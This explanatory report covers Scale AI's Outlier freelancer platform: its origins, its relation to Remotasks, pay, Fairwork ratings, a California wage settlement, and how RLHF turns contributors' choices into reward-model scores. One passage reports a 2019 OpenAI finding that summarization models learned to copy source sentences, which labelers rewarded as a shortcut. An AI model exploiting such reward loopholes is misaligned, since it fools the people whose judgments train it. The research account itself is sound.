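# Outlier and its place in Scale AI's data-labeling business

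## From labeling images to judging chatbot answers: how Outlier began

Outlier is an online platform that Scale AI, an American data company, uses to recruit and pay freelancers to write and judge training material for generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. Many of these freelancers have degrees or specialist skills. One Outlier advertisement for programmers, on the job site Wellfound, offers work writing and answering computer science questions and ranking AI-generated code. Scale calls the freelancers contributors, while Outlier markets them as "experts", a term it uses for college graduates as well as people with doctorates.

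Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016, building on a project Wang had entered in the startup program Y Combinator. Its early clients included the self-driving car company Cruise and the carmaker Tesla, according to VnExpress' *From MIT dropout to AI mogul*. Scale sold data labeling (also called annotation), which is human work that produces or marks up examples for training or testing an AI system. A driving system, for example, learns to recognize pedestrians from many pictures in which people have already marked them, and Scale supplied such pictures. Its business has since widened. When it announced a new chief executive in July 2026, Scale AI (2026) described two core businesses, data for the most advanced AI models and applications that run on top of them. Meta, the owner of Facebook, took a 49% stake in Scale in 2025 and hired Wang, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing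 out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025).

The labor came from Remotasks, a platform for freelance labelers that Scale opened in 2017. VnExpress calls it a subsidiary that hired affordable overseas workers, and reports that Guo recruited some of them through Facebook groups. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) describes it as a "global platform designed for flexible, gig-based data annotation work". It says that most of the workers are part-time or use Remotasks to supplement a main income, and that the number of tasks rises and falls with demand.

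### What the contributor has to know

Outlining a car in a street photograph takes patience, decent eyesight and a page of instructions. Once the instructions cover the awkward cases, such as whether a car on a billboard counts, nearly everyone agrees on where the car is. Mistakes are easy to catch because a reviewer can see at a glance that an outline cuts through a door, and a program can measure the difference between two contributors' outlines.

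Chatbot answers are often much harder to check than image labels. Suppose a chatbot gives two proofs of the same theorem, both written confidently, but one divides by a quantity that may be zero. Someone who has studied the subject will notice the error, while someone who hasn't may well choose whichever proof is longer or tidier. A legal answer can also read well even though it relies on a repealed statute or applies the wrong state's law.

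Plenty of chatbot work suits a generalist, a contributor who needs fluent language and care but no specialist training. In Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025), the freelance journalist Eliza Partika describes checking a cover letter from Meta's chatbot for relevant experience, sound grammar and the right tone. When a user asks about Hamlet's soliloquy, Partika also has to verify that the analysis fits current thinking about the play, and for science or math, "I look it up." A contributor can look up a melting point but may find no source to check a new proof against. For such tasks, a customer wants contributors like those Scale AI profiled in November 2024, who included a former competitor in the International Math Olympiad and a software engineer with a doctorate in computer science.

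### How a choice between two answers trains a chatbot

A contributor's knowledge matters so much because developers use the contributor's judgment to train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward the answers that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used for an earlier model called InstructGPT.

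Training a chatbot on human feedback starts with people writing good answers to a set of prompts, which the developer trains the model to imitate. The model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a contributor picks the best one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a separate reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how much people would like an answer to a given prompt. In the last stage, the reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model discourages answers that score well but make no sense. Because the reward model scores answers in place of the contributors, their earlier mistakes carry over into the chatbot's training.

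The link between choices and scores is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, then, in the form given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If answer A scores 1.2 and the other answer scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the reward model predicts that a contributor will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same prediction.

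Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the scores from contributors' choices. If the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, each choice of A widens the gap slightly, in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model had assigned to B being chosen. Each choice of B narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73. These changes cancel out when 73 in 100 contributors choose A. More generally, if a share q of contributors choose A, the gap settles at ln(q / (1 − q)).

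Now suppose A is the sound proof and B the flawed one, but nobody in the pool can tell which is which. Everyone guesses, so q is one half and the gap is zero. The reward model gives both proofs the same score, and training a chatbot on those scores does not favor sound proofs. The table works out some intermediate cases. It assumes that contributors who can tell always choose correctly and that the others choose at random, except in the bottom row.

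| Contributors who can tell which proof is sound | Share who choose the sound proof | Score gap that the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 40% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 |
| None; all guess | 50% | 0 |
| None; most like the flawed proof's polish | 30% | −0.85 |

Pure guessing is wasteful but fairly benign. Even when only one contributor in ten knows the answer, the gap still has the right sign, and a customer with enough money can buy enough judgments to find it. A shared bias is worse, because more judgments of the same kind only make the reward model surer that the polished wrong answer is the better one. (In practice a developer rarely pays a hundred people to compare one pair. The reward model pools what it learns from similar pairs, and the same arithmetic applies to the pool.)

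Contributors could admit that they don't know. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early source of the method, had people compare short video clips and allowed them to mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. Clips marked equally good got half a vote each, and the researchers left incomparable pairs out of the data. Abstaining keeps some noise out of the reward model's training data, but it doesn't give a customer the judgments on proofs they need.

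### Scale's early work for OpenAI

Scale was collecting people's judgments of AI-written text four years before Outlier existed. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used Scale to collect the human labels for OpenAI's experiments with the language model GPT-2, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. A labeler saw a passage with four possible continuations, or four summaries, and picked the best. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to make the model continue stories in a happier or more vivid style, while the summarization models used up to 60,000. The paper does not report how many labelers took part.

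None of this work required a degree. For one task, labelers had to choose "the most positive and happy continuation". People still disagreed a great deal. Two people choosing at random among four options would agree 25% of the time. Scale's labelers agreed with each other 38% of the time on the happiness task and 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with each other only about 61% or 62% of the time.

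Scale AI had developed its quality control for tasks with a right answer. Its own account of the OpenAI job, *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019), acknowledges that the subjectivity of the work and the speed OpenAI wanted were a new challenge, even though the company was already labeling millions of items a day. Scale had a few trusted labelers work through a large batch of examples and kept the ones that several of them agreed on. It then mixed these into the freelancers' ordinary work as hidden tests and filtered out the people who did badly.

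The summarization models trained purely on these preferences learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% for Reddit posts and 84% to 16% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues thought the models copied partly because it was the easiest way to be accurate, since the instructions penalized inaccuracy and included nothing about copying. They also suspected that some labelers worked faster by checking for copied text as a test of accuracy, and wrote that they had "failed to detect and penalize this behavior".

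This looks like a real example of the bottom row of the table, since a habit common among the labelers became a habit of the model. But it is weaker evidence for hiring experts than it might seem, because the labelers were able to read a news article. They took a shortcut because the instructions were loose and the turnaround was fast, and lawyers working under the same conditions might have done the same.

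OpenAI supervised its labelers more closely in the next round. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), it recruited them through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them to go through training, kept those who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers, and discussed hard cases with them in a chat room and sometimes on video calls.

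InstructGPT followed in 2022, with a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired on Upwork and through Scale. The figure covers both sources, so Scale's part of the team was smaller than 40. Scale AI (2022) calls its recruits "specialized labelers", but the screening test that Ouyang and colleagues describe had little to do with academic specialism. It measured how sensitive people were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted harmful output. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is an efficient way to buy comparisons, since a ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time. (The 2019 figures are not comparable, because those labelers were choosing one answer out of four.)

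The result made a strong commercial case for human feedback. On prompts like those OpenAI's customers submitted, labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The work of a few dozen careful generalists had improved a model's ability to follow instructions more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

Some accounts date the start of Scale's RLHF work with OpenAI too late. Fast Company Middle East's *How Scale became the go-to company for AI training*, from late 2024, puts it at "about three years ago", roughly two years after the GPT-2 paper. The relationship was winding down by June 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs, and that OpenAI had been looking to other providers for more specialized data. The remark was uncomfortable for Scale, which had created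 Outlier to supply specialized data.

### The record of the launch

Scale dates Outlier to 2023. In *A New Era of Outlier*, Zhu (2024) wrote that the growth of generative AI that year created a demand for data "requiring expertise across all domains of human knowledge", which spurred the platform's creation. A December 2024 post on Scale AI's blog, Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025), and Nieman Lab also date it to 2023. All of these sources are from 2024 or later, and none gives a month. No launch announcement, exact launch date, or dated job advertisement from 2023 has been found, nor has an archived copy from that year of tryoutlier.com, the platform's early web address.

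The earliest dated trace of Outlier is a review on Handshake, a recruiting site for students and graduates, by a software developer in Arcata, California, who dates the job to December 2023. The review appears on Handshake's employer profile *Outlier (Scale AI)*, which links to tryoutlier.com. The reviewer mentions a coding interview, online training with quizzes, a Slack channel for each project, an expected 15 hours a week and the "Platinum coding team". This is a single anonymous review, and the date refers to the job, so the profile could have acquired its name later. Still, an operation with this much training and organization had probably been running for at least some weeks.

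Scale's statement about Remotasks, from 7 September 2023, discusses RLHF but does not mention Outlier. The omission proves little, since the statement was short and about a different platform. Together with the Arcata review, it makes the last four months of 2023 a reasonable guess, though only a guess, for when Outlier started recruiting under its own name.

The record is clearer in 2024. In February an Outlier recruiter wrote to Celia Hack, a radio reporter in Kansas, who posted the message on Twitter with a sour comment about being paid to make her own job obsolete. In March another Handshake reviewer complained of having been recruited for Outlier and then contracted for Remotasks. Outlier's Handshake description invited people with writing experience or "deep expertise" in their field, so it was recruiting broadly from early on. Scale also advertised under its own name for PhDs, at $50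 an hour, in Y Combinator's job listings, but the advertisement is undated and does not mention Outlier, so it does not help date the launch.

The 2015 date sometimes given for Outlier is when Sean Byrnes founded a different company, a business analytics firm called Outlier AI that ceased to exist after an acquisition in 2022. Upwork's *What is Outlier AI?* combines the two companies' histories, as if Scale had taken over the older product and changed its purpose, but nothing in Scale's own account supports that.

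On 1 November 2024, Xiaote Zhu, until then Scale's Head of Generative AI Operations, announced that she had been appointed Outlier's first general manager. The platform had been running for at least most of a year. Much of what Zhu promised was meant to fix existing problems: quicker answers to support questions, pay rates that contributors could see while doing a task, and clearer project requirements. She told Fast Company Middle East that such challenges were "very common" for a platform growing that fast. She also announced a test of Expert Match, a feature that would let customers search for contributors, screen them and invite them to a project directly.

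## Why Scale gave expert work a separate brand

Scale has publicly explained why it wanted experts, and reporting from the time supports its explanation. No public statement from Scale about why it recruited them under a new name, Outlier, has turned up, so every account of that choice is partly guesswork.

### The demand for experts

Scale's explanation, as Zhu gave it, is that generative AI created a demand for expert data in 2023. Outlier adds on its about page that advanced models need structured knowledge that "traditional crowdsourcing platforms can't provide".

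This is marketing copy, but the demand was real. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than two dozen labelers, called chatbot training the hottest job on the market. It tended to pay better than other labeling because it required expertise or fluency in a particular language, and some specialist work paid $50 an hour or more. Demand was also erratic. A developer might want thousands of labelers for months, then a dozen specialists of one type, then thousands again.

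However, Remotasks was already doing some of this work. A woman in Texas whom Dzieza calls Anna answered a generic listing for online work, passed a Remotasks exam and joined a Slack room of 1,500 people who were training a chatbot, which she later discovered was Google DeepMind's Sparrow. Remotasks also had a team that monitored workers' profiles and qualifications and suggested jobs to suit them, according to Fairwork (2023), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin that rates online work platforms.

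Scale could have added a specialist tier to Remotasks, with stricter checks and higher pay. It could also have recruited under its own name, as it did in the Y Combinator advertisement for PhDs. A customer paying for a mathematician wants to know that a mathematician did the work, and this is easier to believe if the platform admits only people with checked credentials. That is a reason to screen experts separately, but separate screening did not require a new brand, since Scale could have called the screened platform Remotasks Expert.

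### Customer confidentiality

In a statement on 7 September 2023, Scale AI wrote that it had set up Remotasks separately "to protect customer confidentiality". Dzieza had reported the same explanation in June, so it predates at least some of that summer's criticism. Neither source mentions Outlier, so applying the explanation to Outlier is an extrapolation.

Confidentiality is a serious concern in data labeling because the instructions show what a developer is building, and thousands of people have to read them. Fairwork (2022), which was critical of the arrangement, accepted that Scale's large corporate projects probably carried "a high degree of commercial sensitivity". Scale also published the names of many customers, which at the time included Toyota, General Motors and the US Army. A labeler who knows that Scale owns Remotasks can compare a puzzling task with that list and make a decent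 guess at the customer, which is much harder for someone who has never heard of Scale.

In practice, the work itself tended to reveal the secrets. A Nairobi student whom Dzieza calls Victor had instructions nearly identical to OpenAI's, so he had probably been training ChatGPT. He hadn't known that Scale owned Remotasks. Another labeler noticed clues in the instructions, searched online and found that he was working for "a 25-year-old billionaire". Separate names also protect customers only while the connection to Scale stays obscure, and Scale's own statement confirmed that connection.

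The argument is weaker still for Outlier. Remotasks already kept Scale's name away from labelers, so a second worker-facing brand added little protection unless Scale thought that too many people had connected the first one to it. And Outlier now advertises that its contributors train AI for "OpenAI, Meta, and Microsoft". It can still conceal which of them is behind a given project, but that is a job for project code names, which Remotasks was already using. (Dzieza's training courses there included Glue Swimsuit and Poster Macadamia.)

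### Distance from complaints about pay

Critics of Scale say it benefits from worker-facing brands in a different way, because they hide the parent company and keep complaints about pay away from it. The best evidence is again about Remotasks. When Dzieza looked in 2023, neither the Remotasks site nor the Scale site mentioned the other. A man he calls Joe, whose Nairobi training camps for Remotasks had produced hundreds of graduates, learned from Dzieza that Scale owned the company.

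Fairwork had made this argument most fully a year earlier. Most such platforms serve customers and workers on one site, but Scale dealt only with customers and left the workers, who numbered more than 240,000 in over 90 countries, to Remotasks. Scale's site had very little information about them. Fairwork argued that customers who can't see the workers know little about their conditions and that local regulators may overlook them. It added that the workers may struggle to find each other and organize, although Remotasks ran forums where they could talk. Scale replied that a dedicated site for workers can make things clearer for them and for the company.

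Most of these harms would follow from separating customers from workers, even if the two sites shared a name. The different names add a narrower risk that a worker with a grievance won't know which company is ultimately responsible, or that a customer who reads about bad pay at Remotasks won't realize it is buying that work. Fairwork was describing risks and did not claim to know Scale's intentions.

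Scale certainly faced complaints that a separate brand could distance from its expert work. Fairwork scores each platform out of 10, with up to two points for each of five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform must earn the first point under a principle before it can earn the second. Fairwork (2025) rated Remotasks again after updating its criteria, so small changes in its score between years mean little.

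| Rating published | Score | What earned the points | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 2 | Managing the supply of work; appeals against disciplinary decisions | Joint 5th of 15 |
| July 2023 | 1 | Managing the supply of work | Joint 7th of 15 |
| May 2025 | 2 | Managing the supply of work; reducing health and safety risks | Joint 9th of 16 |

Remotasks never earned a point for pay. To earn the first pay point under the 2025 criteria, a platform must have safeguards against non-payment, pay workers within an agreed time, let them choose to be paid in a recognized national currency and give them regular access to their earnings. To earn the second, it must ensure that the vast majority of workers earn at least the local minimum wage after costs, and that workers see a reasonable time estimate before accepting a task.

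These scores don't prove that Remotasks violated Fairwork's standards. Under Fairwork's rules, a missing point means that its researchers could not find enough evidence to award it, though *Meta's $15 Billion Scale AI Deal Could Leave Gig Workers Behind* (Perrigo, 2025) reported that Remotasks had "failed to meet" basic standards on pay, contracts, management and representation. Remotasks was also not unusually bad for its industry, since Amazon Mechanical Turk scored zero in all three years.

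The scoring is also all-or-nothing within each point, which led to a dispute in 2025. Remotasks had made 11 changes, including 30 days' notice of new contract terms, a base payment for time spent loading and reading a task, and a process for contesting a deactivated account. It still received no points for contracts or management. Scale complained in a published comment that the evaluation was "overly subjective in key areas" and did not capture its progress. The complaint about progress is reasonable, since a platform can meet most of the conditions for a point and get no credit. But Scale's detailed objections were about contracts and management, and it mentioned the base payments without arguing that Remotasks had earned a point for pay.

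Whatever Scale intended, the Remotasks name did little to keep the company out of critical press coverage. Pixel Envy's *Behind the ‘A.I.’ Boom, an Army of Workers in ‘Digital Sweatshops’* quotes the Washington Post's August 2023 report, which named Scale as the owner and accused it of very low pay and of routinely delaying or withholding payments to workers. In a September statement, Scale said that its economists reviewed pay every quarter against local costs, and that nearly 75% of more than 5,000 Remotasks workers in an anonymous survey had rated their experience 4 or 5 out of 5. Scale ran the survey and gave no response rate. After that summer's coverage, a second brand was unlikely to keep Scale's name out of the press for long.

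Scale didn't need a new brand to keep legal distance from its contributors either. The PhD advertisement appeared under Scale's own name, but the recruits were to contract with an affiliate, Smart Ecosystem, Inc., which is also the company behind Outlier.

### A name without Remotasks' reputation

A simpler possibility is that graduates would be easier to recruit under a name other than Remotasks. This is a fairly natural inference, but no source has been found in which Scale or anyone who worked there gives this reason. By September 2023, a programmer or lawyer who searched for Remotasks could have found a score of 1 out of 10, accounts of Kenyan labelers' pay falling from $5–10 an hour to $1–3, and a newspaper report about "digital sweatshops".

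The name "Remotasks" might have been a problem even without the bad press. It suggests small jobs done from far away, which is accurate but unlikely to flatter someone with a doctorate, while "Outlier" suggests that the recruit is exceptional. Scale could have wanted a more flattering name even if it had nothing to hide.

Some evidence counts against the inference. The journalists Nieman Lab interviewed about working for Outlier had not known this type of work existed until shortly before they took it up. People like them would have had no opinion of Remotasks to overcome, at least until they looked it up. Scale may also have chosen the new name before the worst of the coverage appeared.

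The evidence for that earlier date is Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), which is dated 15 May 2023 and marked as updated on 1 July 2024. If the May date is Outlier's own, Scale was preparing the platform about seven months before the Arcata developer's job and a month before Dzieza's article. But Scale may have adapted the policy from an older one for Remotasks and kept its date. Some shared drafting is plausible, since Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* has since covered both platforms.

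### Did Outlier hide its owner?

Outlier's later recruiting material names Scale openly, which is evidence against the idea that Scale created the brand to conceal itself. Scale AI's *Economics Expertise Sought for AI Training*, an advertisement for economists, was online under Scale's own company profile by November 2024. In an announcement that month, Zhu called Outlier part of the Scale family. JobTeaser's *Outlier*, a profile on a student recruiting site, describes the platform as "owned and operated by Scale AI", as does Outlier's *Copywriter (Freelance)* (2025), a job advertisement from November 2025. Outlier's about page has "In Collaboration with Scale AI" at the top.

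At least one recruit knew about Scale earlier than this. The Handshake reviewer who complained in March 2024 described being "recruited by Scale AI for Outlier AI" and then contracted for Remotasks, and suspected that the confusion was deliberate. This is one angry, anonymous review, but the reviewer already knew Scale was involved and was surprised by Remotasks.

That fits a pattern in the later material. Outlier's about page names Scale and contrasts Outlier with traditional crowdsourcing platforms, but it doesn't mention that Scale has run one, Remotasks, since 2017. If the new brand was keeping any name from recruits by then, it was more likely Remotasks than Scale. This favors the recruiting explanation over the idea that Scale was hiding itself, although companies normally leave out sister brands anyway.

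The privacy policy is the main exception. Even after the July 2024 update, it defined Outlier as Smart Ecosystem, Inc. and its affiliates and did not name Scale AI. It listed customers, service providers and unnamed "affiliates" among the possible recipients of contributors' data. Contributors who had handed over a driver's license had good reason to want more detail about who might see it. The omission is weak evidence of a plan to conceal Scale, though, because lawyers usually name the company that is a party to the agreement, and the Handshake review shows that Scale's role was publicly known by then.

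None of this shows what recruits saw in 2023. Outlier's homepage and advertisements from that year have not been found, nor has the original wording of the privacy policy. Scale could have kept its name off Outlier at first and added it after reporters had made the connection well known. Its later openness is therefore evidence against concealment as a lasting purpose of the brand, but much weaker evidence against it as an original motive.

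Scale's internal papers from the first half of 2023 could probably show why it created a separate brand. If the reason was confidentiality, customers should have asked, in contracts or sales correspondence, for a worker-facing brand other than Remotasks. If the reason was recruiting, Scale's recruiters may have run the same advertisement under several names and compared how many qualified people applied, or kept notes on candidates who withdrew after looking up Remotasks. If Scale wanted distance from complaints, the evidence is more likely to be in messages between the legal and press teams. The most useful document might be the script that Outlier's first recruiters used, because an instruction not to mention Scale would be hard to explain as marketing. Confidentiality could still explain it, though, unless the papers also showed why someone wrote the instruction.

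## How Remotasks and Outlier divided the work

By the usual account, Remotasks handles images and driving data while Outlier handles language models. Fast Company Middle East gave roughly this account in late 2024, describing Remotasks as the smaller platform, which worked mostly with freelancers outside the US and was "still focused primarily on computer vision and autonomous cars". (Computer vision is software that interprets images and video.) Outlier was advertising for people who knew Norwegian, Farsi, law, music, philosophy or "self help".

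This description may well be fair for late 2024, but it is inaccurate for the earlier period. Remotasks was hiring experts to train language models before Outlier existed and was still looking for them after Outlier opened.

### Who did the language work

WIRED reported in February 2024 that Remotasks had hired a mathematician for OpenAI work in October 2022, at up to $60 an hour. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, so Scale was already paying for specialist work on language models before most people had used one. The earliest date on any Outlier document is seven months later, on its privacy policy, and that date is uncertain.

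The example of one mathematician shows that Remotasks did some expert work, but not how much. WIRED also found that Remotasks was still advertising for nuclear physicists in January 2024. If the Arcata developer's review is accurate, Outlier already had a coding team by then, so the two platforms were recruiting experts at the same time. Remotasks also had generalists working on chatbots, such as the Texan who trained Sparrow.

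In November 2024, Wellfound's *Scale AI Jobs* included a two-month-old advertisement in which Outlier also sought "talented Nuclear Physics experts". Remotasks and Outlier had both advertised for this specialism within about eight months. It looks as though the work moved from one platform to the other, but two advertisements aren't enough to rule out that both were recruiting physicists all along.

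Outlier was not reserved for experts either. In September 2024 it advertised for people to answer questions about sound engineering and check the accuracy of AI-written text, under contract with Smart Ecosystem, the Scale affiliate behind the platform. The qualifications it listed included a degree or professional experience in the field, as well as ordinary professional writing, but Outlier stressed that none was mandatory.

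The overlap may have lasted into 2025. In March of that year, Nieman Lab grouped Remotasks with Outlier among platforms where people write test prompts and grade the accuracy and grammar of a model's answers. The description covers several platforms at once, so it is only modest evidence of what Remotasks itself offered. No evidence has turned up that Outlier offered driving-data work, such as an advertisement for people to outline cars. The usual account therefore seems to be right that driving data stayed with Remotasks, but wrong about language models, which both platforms worked on.

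### Place and pay

Remotasks and Outlier differed more in where their workers were than in subject matter, but the geographic split was incomplete. Remotasks drew most of its workers from outside the US. Outlier also recruited abroad. Its sound-engineering work was open to applicants anywhere, with a preference for the United States, and an October 2024 advertisement for Russian writers was open worldwide. The July 2024 version of Outlier's privacy policy lists a Philippine company, Smart Ecosystem Philippines, Inc., among the affiliates that handle contributors' data.

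WIRED found that advertised pay for language-model work on Remotasks ranged sevenfold, from $5.64 an hour for Bulgarian writers to $40 for infectious-disease experts. Part of that gap reflects how scarce the experts' knowledge is, and part probably reflects location, since Scale AI reviewed Remotasks pay against local costs. A company that sets pay this way will offer less for the same task in a cheaper country, even to equally skilled workers.

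Outlier's *Remote AI Training for Russian Writers* offered $27.50 to $30 an hour, about five times what Remotasks had offered Bulgarian writers earlier that year. The comparison is suggestive but rough, because the languages differ and a worldwide advertisement also reaches Russian speakers in expensive cities such as Berlin or New York. But Outlier quoted the same range to applicants everywhere, and if it paid that range, writers in cheaper countries had good reason to prefer it to Remotasks.

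Specialists had less reason to prefer Outlier. Its sound-engineering work paid up to $31 an hour, less than Remotasks offered infectious-disease experts and about half of what it had offered the mathematician. A rare subject seems to have raised pay on either platform, so the new brand alone did not mean higher pay. Scale AI's *AI Training for Poetry Writing* also suggests this. Scale wanted professional poets, accepted only US residents and offered the equivalent of $25 an hour, less than Outlier offered Russian writers anywhere in the world.

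The poetry advertisement also shows why such rates can mislead. Scale set the earnings per task and converted them to an hourly figure, which is accurate only if the task takes as long as Scale expects. A poet who gets $25 for a task meant to last an hour but spends 90 minutes on it earns $16.67 an hour.

| | Remotasks | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Images and driving data; also chatbot training, including mathematics and physics | Language-model work for experts and generalists; no driving work found |
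| Place | Worldwide, mostly outside the US | Worldwide, with some preference for US applicants |
| Advertised hourly pay | $5.64 to $40 in WIRED's early 2024 report; up to $60 for a mathematician in 2022 | $27.50 to $30 for Russian writers and up to $31 for sound engineering, autumn 2024 |
| Contracting company | Not established for 2023 or 2024 | Smart Ecosystem, Inc. |

### How the balance shifted in 2024

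As language models took up more of the business, recruitment moved toward the US and Europe. In March 2024 Remotasks left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan.

A shortage of English speakers can't explain the choice, since English is an official language in all three countries. US export restrictions are also an unlikely reason. Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which also apply to Remotasks, bar contributors from working in countries under such restrictions and name six: Ukraine, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. None of the countries Remotasks left is on the list, though the guidelines are undated and the list may have changed since 2024.

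The closures could reflect a move toward expert work in richer countries and a fall in demand for the simpler tasks that many Kenyan contributors had done. Fraud could explain them equally well, because a platform that can't tell who is using an account may find it cheaper to leave a country than to police accounts there. The timing suggests some link with Outlier's growth. By the end of the year, Remotasks was the smaller of Scale's two platforms, after six years as its main source of freelance labor.

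### Whether Remotasks still operates

Remotasks probably still exists in 2026, but it is much less clear what work it offers. The best evidence is in Scale's legal documents. The privacy policy that has covered both Outlier and Remotasks since 24 September 2025 lists the Remotasks website among Scale's contributor platforms, and the guidelines, which were online in May 2026, name Remotasks alongside Outlier. But a company can leave a dormant site in such documents for years, so neither proves that anyone was doing paid tasks there.

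Two advice sites for online workers give more detail but are less reliable. Bryant (2026), in a post updated in June on a blog about making money, says Remotasks offers work reviewing AI responses and evaluating content. AI Gig Jobs lists weekly payments and a minimum withdrawal of $5, but adds that Remotasks has "largely migrated" to Outlier. Both accounts could be true if Remotasks survived as a small platform after most of its work moved. Neither site is a strong enough source to settle the matter, and Scale has not confirmed a migration in any statement found so far.

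If these sites are right, Remotasks now does some of the work that is supposed to distinguish Outlier from it. No recent source shows whether the driving work continues there. Scale AI now gives Remotasks little prominence. One list of resources on its website names Outlier as its platform and the Human Frontier Collective (HFC) as its fellowship, but omits Remotasks. Scale has therefore added at least one more name for specialist work since it created Outlier: the Collective, which has its own contributor site.

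### One set of companies behind the names

The Handshake reviewer complained about being contracted for Remotasks, so the separation may instead have been partly cosmetic from the start. A signed contract from March 2024 would settle what happened, but none has been found. Outlier's later advertisements don't confirm the reviewer's account. The ones that name a contracting company, from September and October 2024, name Smart Ecosystem.

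If the reviewer signed with Smart Ecosystem and then received a login for the Remotasks site, they could easily have described this as a contract with Remotasks. Alternatively, Scale may have moved new recruits to whichever platform had work that week. Both explanations are plausible, given how closely the platforms later shared their administration, but the review is one person's unconfirmed report.

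Outlier's contributors sign up with a company called Smart Ecosystem. Scale's poetry advertisement describes it as "a Scale affiliate", which normally means a company under the same ownership or control. The July 2024 privacy policy covered only Outlier's site and systems. The September 2025 policy covers all of Scale's contributor platforms. It lists Scale AI, Inc. first among the companies responsible for the data and includes Smart Ecosystem as one of its affiliates.

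The newer policy also gives customers more access to contributors' information. In 2024, Outlier reserved the right to share personal information with customers to show that it had confirmed a contributor's identity. Scale now says it may share contributors' names, locations, education and work history to match them with projects, on both Remotasks and Outlier.

Contributors on every platform follow the same guidelines on honesty, confidentiality and security, and even those on Remotasks report security problems to an Outlier email address. The guidelines also forbid contributors from moving project material from one platform to another. Scale evidently wants to keep the platforms' projects separate, which fits its explanation that separate platforms protect customers' confidentiality, but this does not require separate companies or even separate management.

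### The McKinney settlement

The guidelines require contributors to present themselves as independent contractors and never as employees. In California, employees are legally entitled to a minimum wage, overtime pay, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of business expenses, but independent contractors are not.

Steve McKinney, a former contributor, sued over the arrangement in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2024. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, the defendants were Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and Scale's top executives, including Wang. McKinney alleged that Scale monitored contributors with software that took periodic screenshots, docked their pay when a task ran past Scale's time estimate and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. King & Siegel is a law firm that seeks clients with similar claims,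 so its commentary leans toward workers, but its account of the terms is specific.

California's ABC test starts from the assumption that a worker is an employee. To overcome it, the company must prove all of the following:

- A: the worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice.
- B: the work falls outside the company's usual business.
- C: the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

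Scale could have made a respectable argument on A. Contributors choose their hours, and the 2025 privacy policy describes platforms that let people "work when and where they want". McKinney's allegations about screenshots and time limits countered that argument, since someone can choose when to start and still work under close control. B looks much harder for Scale, because it sells training data and the contributors produce it. A freelance copywriter with a dozen other clients might satisfy C, but this would not help Scale if it failed on B. The rule about what contributors call themselves would not help either, since the test depends on the working relationship, not its label.

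The parties settled the wage claims through mediation before trial, so no court ruled on them. Scale denied liability, and the court preliminarily approved a $12.5 million fund. The class consists of everyone who worked as a contributor for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. Preliminary approval normally allows the parties to notify class members, who can object before the judge's final decision. King & Siegel's post was online by August 2026, and no report of final approval had turned up by early December.

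The class definition largely does not depend on which brand a contributor worked under. The class period begins more than two years before Scale created Outlier, so the class cannot be limited to Outlier's contributors, and a Californian who labeled images on Remotasks should qualify if the contract was with Scale or Smart Ecosystem. Clarkson Law Firm filed a class action in the same court in the same month, almost certainly this one, and describes it as a case against Scale and subsidiaries "including Outlier AI and Remotasks". King & Siegel calls Outlier and Remotasks platforms, which fits the contracts better, since Smart Ecosystem is the company that signs up Outlier's contributors.

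Eligibility for the settlement depends far more on where contributors are than on which platform they used. A contributor in Los Angeles could claim for work on either platform, while one in Nairobi who did identical tasks could not claim at all. Because Remotasks recruited mostly outside the US, the settlement leaves out most of the people who worked there. Scale agreed to settle claims from contributors to its affiliate, Smart Ecosystem, together with those from its own, but without a ruling, the settlement does not establish that the two companies are one employer.

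The European privacy group noyb also announced five complaints against Outlier's parent company, Scale AI, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, over tracking and biometric identity checks on Outlier (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its data practices and requires consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

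## What Outlier contributes to Scale's business

AI developers buy training data from Scale, and Outlier supplies many of the people who produce it. We found no public figure for Outlier's own revenue, so the best clues to its importance are how much its contributors have earned and which customers kept buying from Scale after Meta took a stake in the company.

### From a customer's request to finished data

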